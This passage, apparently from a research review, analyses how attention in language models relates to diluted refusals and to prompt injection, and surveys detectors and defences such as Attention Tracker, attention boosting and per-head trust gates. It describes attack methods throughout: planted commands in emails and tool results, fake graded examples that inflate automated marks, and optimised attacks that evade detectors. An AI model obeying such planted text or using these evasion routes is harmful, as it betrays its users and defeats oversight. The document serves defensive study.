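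Too little training on long inputs and diluted attention are compatible explanations, because training on long inputs might work by teaching a model to keep attending to a harmful passage surrounded by a lot of other text.

### Why filler can be harmless in fact lookup but not for refusals

Random numbers barely hurt performance in Liu's lookup test, where the attention heads had an exact phrase to match and nothing in the filler resembled it. A safety classifier has no exact phrase to match and must recognize many kinds of harm, often from indirect wording, so harmful text probably stands out less from ordinary text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that explicit harm was easier to detect than implicit harm, which fits this explanation.

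Refusal also has a competitor that doesn't depend on the filler, namely the model's general tendency to be helpful. In lookup, weak support for the right number can be enough if no other number has any. To produce a refusal, the support has to outweigh the tendency to comply. Suppose a passage adds 6 times its attention share to the logit of the right response, and that complying starts with a lead of 2. With these invented figures and only two possible responses in each case:

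| Attention share of the passage | Probability of the right number | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The same loss of attention leaves the right number as the most likely answer but turns a probable refusal into probable compliance.

A model may find the harmful request in a long text and still not refuse it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models and treats recognizing harm and refusing as separate steps. Training on harmless data could weaken refusals even when researchers could still tell from a model's internal activity that a request was harmful. Long text might have a similar effect, but the study changed the models' training, not the length of their input.

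The same type of filler can have opposite effects on looking up a fact and detecting unsafe text. Text that resembles the right passage makes a fact harder to look up, but in *LongGuard*, Wikipedia text on the same topic as the unsafe passage raised recall by about 2 to 4 points compared with random text. A classifier doesn't have to pick out one passage, so related text can make it more likely to flag the input.

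## Does prompt injection succeed by competing for attention?

A single planted line can be enough for prompt injection to succeed, without a long context or hundreds of examples. Experiments indicate that attention to the planted text contributes to at least some successful attacks, and that defences controlling attention can prevent many of them. But there is little direct evidence for the proposed explanation that the planted line works by drawing attention away from the user's request.

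### From the user's request to the planted one

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email that contains a line telling the assistant to forward some files. When the model is about to answer, some heads at the last token seem to attend to text that specifies the task. If they select text because it resembles an instruction, the user's request and the planted line both match, just as two nouns can both match a verb's retrieval cue. The softmax divides attention between them, and each head adds a mixture of both to the last token's residual stream. If the planted line dominates the mixture, later layers may begin the attacker's task.

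For example, let the user's request have a weight of 4 in such a head (the exponential of its score), and let all the other harmless text have a combined weight of 1. With these invented numbers, the attention shares are:

| Planted line | Share of the user's request | Share of the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 |
| Same score as the request | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Score higher by 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

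This account needs evidence that attention moves in this way, and also that the movement makes the model obey.

### The distraction effect

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that attention does move in some heads, and called this the distraction effect. To find those heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences. They gave a model a trivial instruction followed by each sentence, with and without a conflicting command at the end. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token gave to the original instruction. They kept the head only if:

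mean without the attack − 4 standard deviations > mean with the attack + 4 standard deviations

In Llama-3-8B, about 3 of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) passed this test. The detector averages the chosen heads' attention to the original instruction. It flags the input if this average, called the focus score, falls below a threshold.

Hung and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Attention Tracker scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on two collections of short prompts, with five open models. On one collection, using all of Llama's heads instead of the selected few lowered the score from 0.986 to 0.821, so most heads add mainly noise.

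Attack types that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction. This fits the competition account, though the attack types also differed in wording and length.

### Attacks that the model ignores

The detector did much worse on agents than on short prompts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents use tools such as a bank account. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Tool results in AgentDojo are long, and the focus scores of harmless and attacked inputs largely overlapped.

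Attention also moved in the opposite direction in many heads. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's request a larger share of attention, relative to the tool's output, when an injection was present. Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee instead trained a classifier that uses changes in both directions, and it scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples. Attention therefore revealed the injections through more than a loss of attention to the user. The evidence is thin, because this part of AgentDojo supplied only 51 samples.

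The result may also be poor because Kawasaki and Lee counted an input as an attack whether or not the model obeyed the injection. If the model ignored many of the injections, its attention may have stayed on the user's request in those cases.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated successful attacks from failed ones. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and compared both groups with the same 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives AUROC for three of their five detectors:

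| Detector | Qwen3.6-35B, successful | Qwen3.6-35B, failed | Gemma-4-26B, successful | Gemma-4-26B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role detector | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield is a classifier trained to detect injections. It detected failed attacks better than successful ones, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy both to recognise and to reject. The role detector, adapted from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion, measures how closely the model's internal representation of the planted text resembles that of a system message.

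The competition account predicts Attention Tracker's pattern, since attention should move most when the model obeys the injected instruction. However, the successful attacks may also have been worded differently from the failed ones. For Gemma, 234 of the 569 successes came from attacks that had failed until a further command was added, so the detector may have responded partly to that command. The added command can't be the whole explanation, because only 53 of Qwen's 800 successes included one and the pattern was just as clear.

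*BASIS* (2026) also distinguishes the presence of an injection from obedience to it. It measures how each head divides its attention between the instruction and the data, then trains one classifier to detect injections and another to predict whether the model will obey them. According to Gupta and Tembey, the first classifier detected injections perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which ones the model would obey. The classifier trained on obedience scored 0.953, though predicting obedience well doesn't establish its cause.

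Attention Tracker also requires access to the model's attention, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in Google's tests, attention separated harmless from hostile inputs overall, but a fixed threshold missed many attacks of one type. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks optimised against Attention Tracker evaded it 66% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another.

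Longer inputs weaken defences in general. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports a test in which a model reviewed a scientific paper containing an injection. The researchers kept the attack the same and supplied the abstract, the abstract with two more sections, or the whole paper. Defences that worked on the short version let more attacks through as the harmless text grew. Without a defence, the model was vulnerable at every length. These results are compatible with the earlier prediction that neutral text matters less than similarity, but the test did not vary similarity.

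### Blocking attention to the planted text

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) blocked attention to the injected text in some middle-to-late layers of Qwen3.5-27B, which reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks (32%). This is causal evidence because the experiment changed the attention and left the input alone. But blocking attention in earlier layers reversed four attacks, and blocking it in the last layers reversed three. With so few cases, the difference between layers could be due to chance. Most attacks still succeeded, either because the injected text had influenced the model through other layers or because something else was responsible.

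Every explanation of prompt injection predicts that blocking attention to the planted line will stop some attacks, because a model can't follow an instruction it can't attend to. That result therefore can't distinguish the competition account, which claims that the line succeeds by taking attention from the user's request, from other explanations. To test this claim, researchers could restore the request's original contribution to each head's output while leaving the planted line's contribution unchanged. If the attack works by displacing the request's contribution, the model should return to the user's task.

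*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) replaced the last token's internal state in runs where the model had obeyed an injection, and measured how often the model then resisted. States associated with resistance had a much larger effect than random noise of the same size. This result helps locate the decision, but it doesn't show whether competition for attention produced it, because the last token's state already contains whatever earlier attention heads copied into it.

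### When more attention doesn't mean more protection

If attention alone decided the outcome, a defensive instruction should protect the model in proportion to the attention it receives. A study of automatic grading from June 2026, Li, Filippov and colleagues' *\*\*Important\*\* You should give me full credits!*, offers some evidence against this. The attacker is a student who adds text to an answer to get a higher mark. The researchers tried three defensive instructions on Qwen3-4B and measured attention averaged over all layers and heads:

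| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention to the defence | Attention to the injection | Reduction in attention to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the answer is data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Warns about hostile content | After the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 | 28% |
| Restates the limits on grading | After the answer | 0.090 | 0.0143 | 32% |

The third instruction received the most attention but reduced attention to the injection much less than the first did. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to position and wording. This is plausible because only text before an injection can change how a transformer encodes it.

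However, the test measured protection by how much attention the injection received, not by whether the student got a higher mark. It therefore counts against the idea that a defence works simply by attracting attention, but not against the idea that attention to the injection drives the attack. Averaging over all heads could also hide the few that matter. The test also doesn't show that defences should always be placed first, since a warning or refusal worked best near the end of a many-shot attack.

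The same study also tested an attack that gives no orders. It adds 32 made-up examples of answers that received full marks, and the model continues the pattern. With a defensive instruction in place, handwritten orders raised the marks Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3% of the time, while the examples raised them 40% of the time. Attention heads that look for instructions probably don't explain this, because the examples contain grades to imitate rather than a rival command. In-context learning explains it more naturally, so not every injection needs to compete as an instruction.

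### Does an injected tool call repeat an earlier one?

An injection might also succeed through induction, without the model choosing the attacker's instruction over the user's. An agent has often called a tool before it encounters planted text, for example to fetch the page that contains the text. A second tool call might then repeat the first.

Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use* examined this possibility in Qwen3-1.7B using attribution graphs, which trace how strongly internal features influence one another and the output. In one successful attack, the graph showed a chain of influence from the token that opened the agent's first, legitimate tool call to the last token. The same two tokens preceded both this call and the one the attack caused. An induction head could have matched those two tokens and promoted the token that followed them the first time, starting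 another tool call.

The researchers pointed out a problem with their explanation. All 544 prompts in that part of their test had the same structure, so induction should have operated in all of them, yet many of the attacks failed. Success also depended on how the injection was phrased and how the tool presented its results. When they put tool results in a separate role instead of mixing them with the assistant's text, the average success rate fell for every tool.

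This rules out repetition as a sufficient cause but not as a contributing one. Induction could make a tool call somewhat more likely in all 544 prompts, while the injected text determines which of them produce one. Zenity Labs still lists repetition as a possible factor in its conclusions. But repetition can't explain why the model calls the attacker's tool. If an induction head kept copying after the start of the call, it would make the name of the earlier tool more likely, so the choice of a different tool has to come from the injected text. To test directly whether repetition contributes, one could switch off the induction heads, or remove the earlier call, and measure how often the attack still works.

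### Boosting the trusted instruction

If a planted line wins because its attention score is too high, a defence could raise the score of the trusted instruction. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a fixed amount B to the score of every token in a marked instruction, in all heads and layers:

new score = old score + B, for tokens in the marked instruction

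This multiplies the instruction's weight by exp(B) before the softmax normalizes the weights. In the last row of the earlier example, multiplying the weight of the user's request by 5 would raise its share from 0.25 to 0.63 and lower the planted line's share from 0.69 to 0.34.

The method helped models follow ordinary instructions. With Llama-3-8B, success at expressing a requested emotion rose from 69% to 88%, and success at adopting a requested persona rose from 86% to 92.5%. The method made no difference on general questions.

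Too much boosting takes attention from text the model needs. A related method, SpotLight, raises the instruction's share of attention to a chosen minimum. When researchers set that minimum too high, a model instructed to sound sad described its sadness instead of answering a request to define art. Guardieiro and colleagues found that a fixed boost caused less of this problem, but their proof also predicts that a large enough boost will suppress useful context.

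None of the study's 15 tasks involved prompt injection, so it gives no attack rates for this defence. Its jailbreaking results are a warning about using boosting for safety. Boosting raised the success rate on those tasks from 0% to 59%, where success apparently means that the model complied with the jailbreak. Boosting strengthens any instruction that someone marks, including a harmful one, so the developer has to decide which instructions to boost.

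### Heads of Security

Boosting treats all heads alike, even though some heads may need to read untrusted text closely. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, instead let each head learn how much attention to give to each kind of source. The software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format. System messages, user messages and the model's own output are normally trusted, and tool results are untrusted. Each head then has a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each pairing of the current token's label with an earlier token's label:

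new weight = gate × exp(score)

If a head has a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the planted line's share of attention in the last row of the example falls from 0.69 to 0.18, and the request's share rises from 0.25 to 0.66. If all the text has the same label, the gate scales all its weights equally, so the shares don't change, except slightly in models with a separate attention sink.

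The researchers trained only the gates, of which Llama-3.3-70B had 46,080. The training data paired a response that followed the user with one that followed an injection, and training made the first more likely. The researchers compared this method with SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of data.

They then trained another language model to write injections, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. The table shows the success rate of the strongest such attacker on 100 new goals:

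| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A benchmark's fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna also resisted all the fixed attacks, but an attacker trained against it succeeded 36% of the time. A low injection rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless the attackers could adapt.

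The rates for Heads of Security may still make the defense look stronger than it is. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS model was less effective than one trained against SecAlign, apparently because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Shilov and colleagues also tested attackers with full access to the model's weights. Those attackers reached a 50% success rate against the gates, though they needed about three times as much computation to do so.

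### What the gates cost

The gates preserved most of Llama-3.3-70B's usefulness. With five worked examples in the prompt, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 56.3% to 54.8%. SecAlign cut it to 16.1%, often because the model answered one of the examples instead of the final question. On three tests of agents, with fixed attacks, the results for the gates were:

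| Test | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, gates | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% | 58.5% | 23.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% | 18.3% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| WASP | 66.5% | 62.2% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The completion rates are for tasks without an attack. Gupta and Tembey note that outside content in AgentDyn can include helpful instructions, which may explain the large loss on that test. An agent that has learned not to follow instructions in tool results will struggle with those tasks. But the loss isn't inevitable, since SecAlign completed 41.7% of them.

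Learning a separate gate for each head was important. Reducing attention to untrusted text equally in all heads of GPT-OSS-20B could lower the attack rate on AgentDojo to 1.5%, but the model then completed only 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, it completed 59.6% at an attack rate of 1.1%.

Most of the learned gates shift attention away from untrusted text. A minority shift attention towards it, and these seem to help the model recognise attacks. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, the original model reported 11% of them. It reported 28% with only the minority of gates active, but 3% with all the gates active. The complete defence makes the model less likely to obey an injection, but also less likely to warn the user about it.

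The gates also changed how the model represented the source of a text. Classifiers like those in Ye and colleagues' study identified tool results more accurately in the gated model and rated injected text as less like a user's message. Gupta and Tembey report that in Ye and colleagues' study, attack success rose from 2% for the injections that looked least like a user's message to 70% for those that looked most like one. Attention and role confusion may therefore be parts of the same process. If a head attends to text that seems to come from the user, mistaking injected text for a user's message raises that text's attention score, and what earlier heads copy can affect how later layers represent the source.

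The success of the gates also does not prove that ordinary attacks work by winning a competition for attention. The gates give each head a reliable label for the source of every token, which the original model had to infer. A defence can use attention to enforce that label even if the original failure arose outside the attention mechanism.

### Who draws the boundary?

Heads of Security depends on those labels being right, but the developer or the surrounding software has to supply them by deciding which text is trusted. This is simple when a web page arrives as a tool result and the user only wants a summary. It is harder when a user asks an agent to install a program by following the instructions on a page, because the agent has to obey some of the outside text. *BASIS* has a similar limitation, since comparing attention to the instruction and to the data requires knowing where each begins.

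Even a correct boundary doesn't stop untrusted text from misleading the model about facts. The gates are meant to let the model read and use tool results, so a false figure in a report could still end up in the summary. A single message can also contain both trusted and untrusted text. If a user pastes an email into a request, the software will treat the email as trusted unless something marks it separately.
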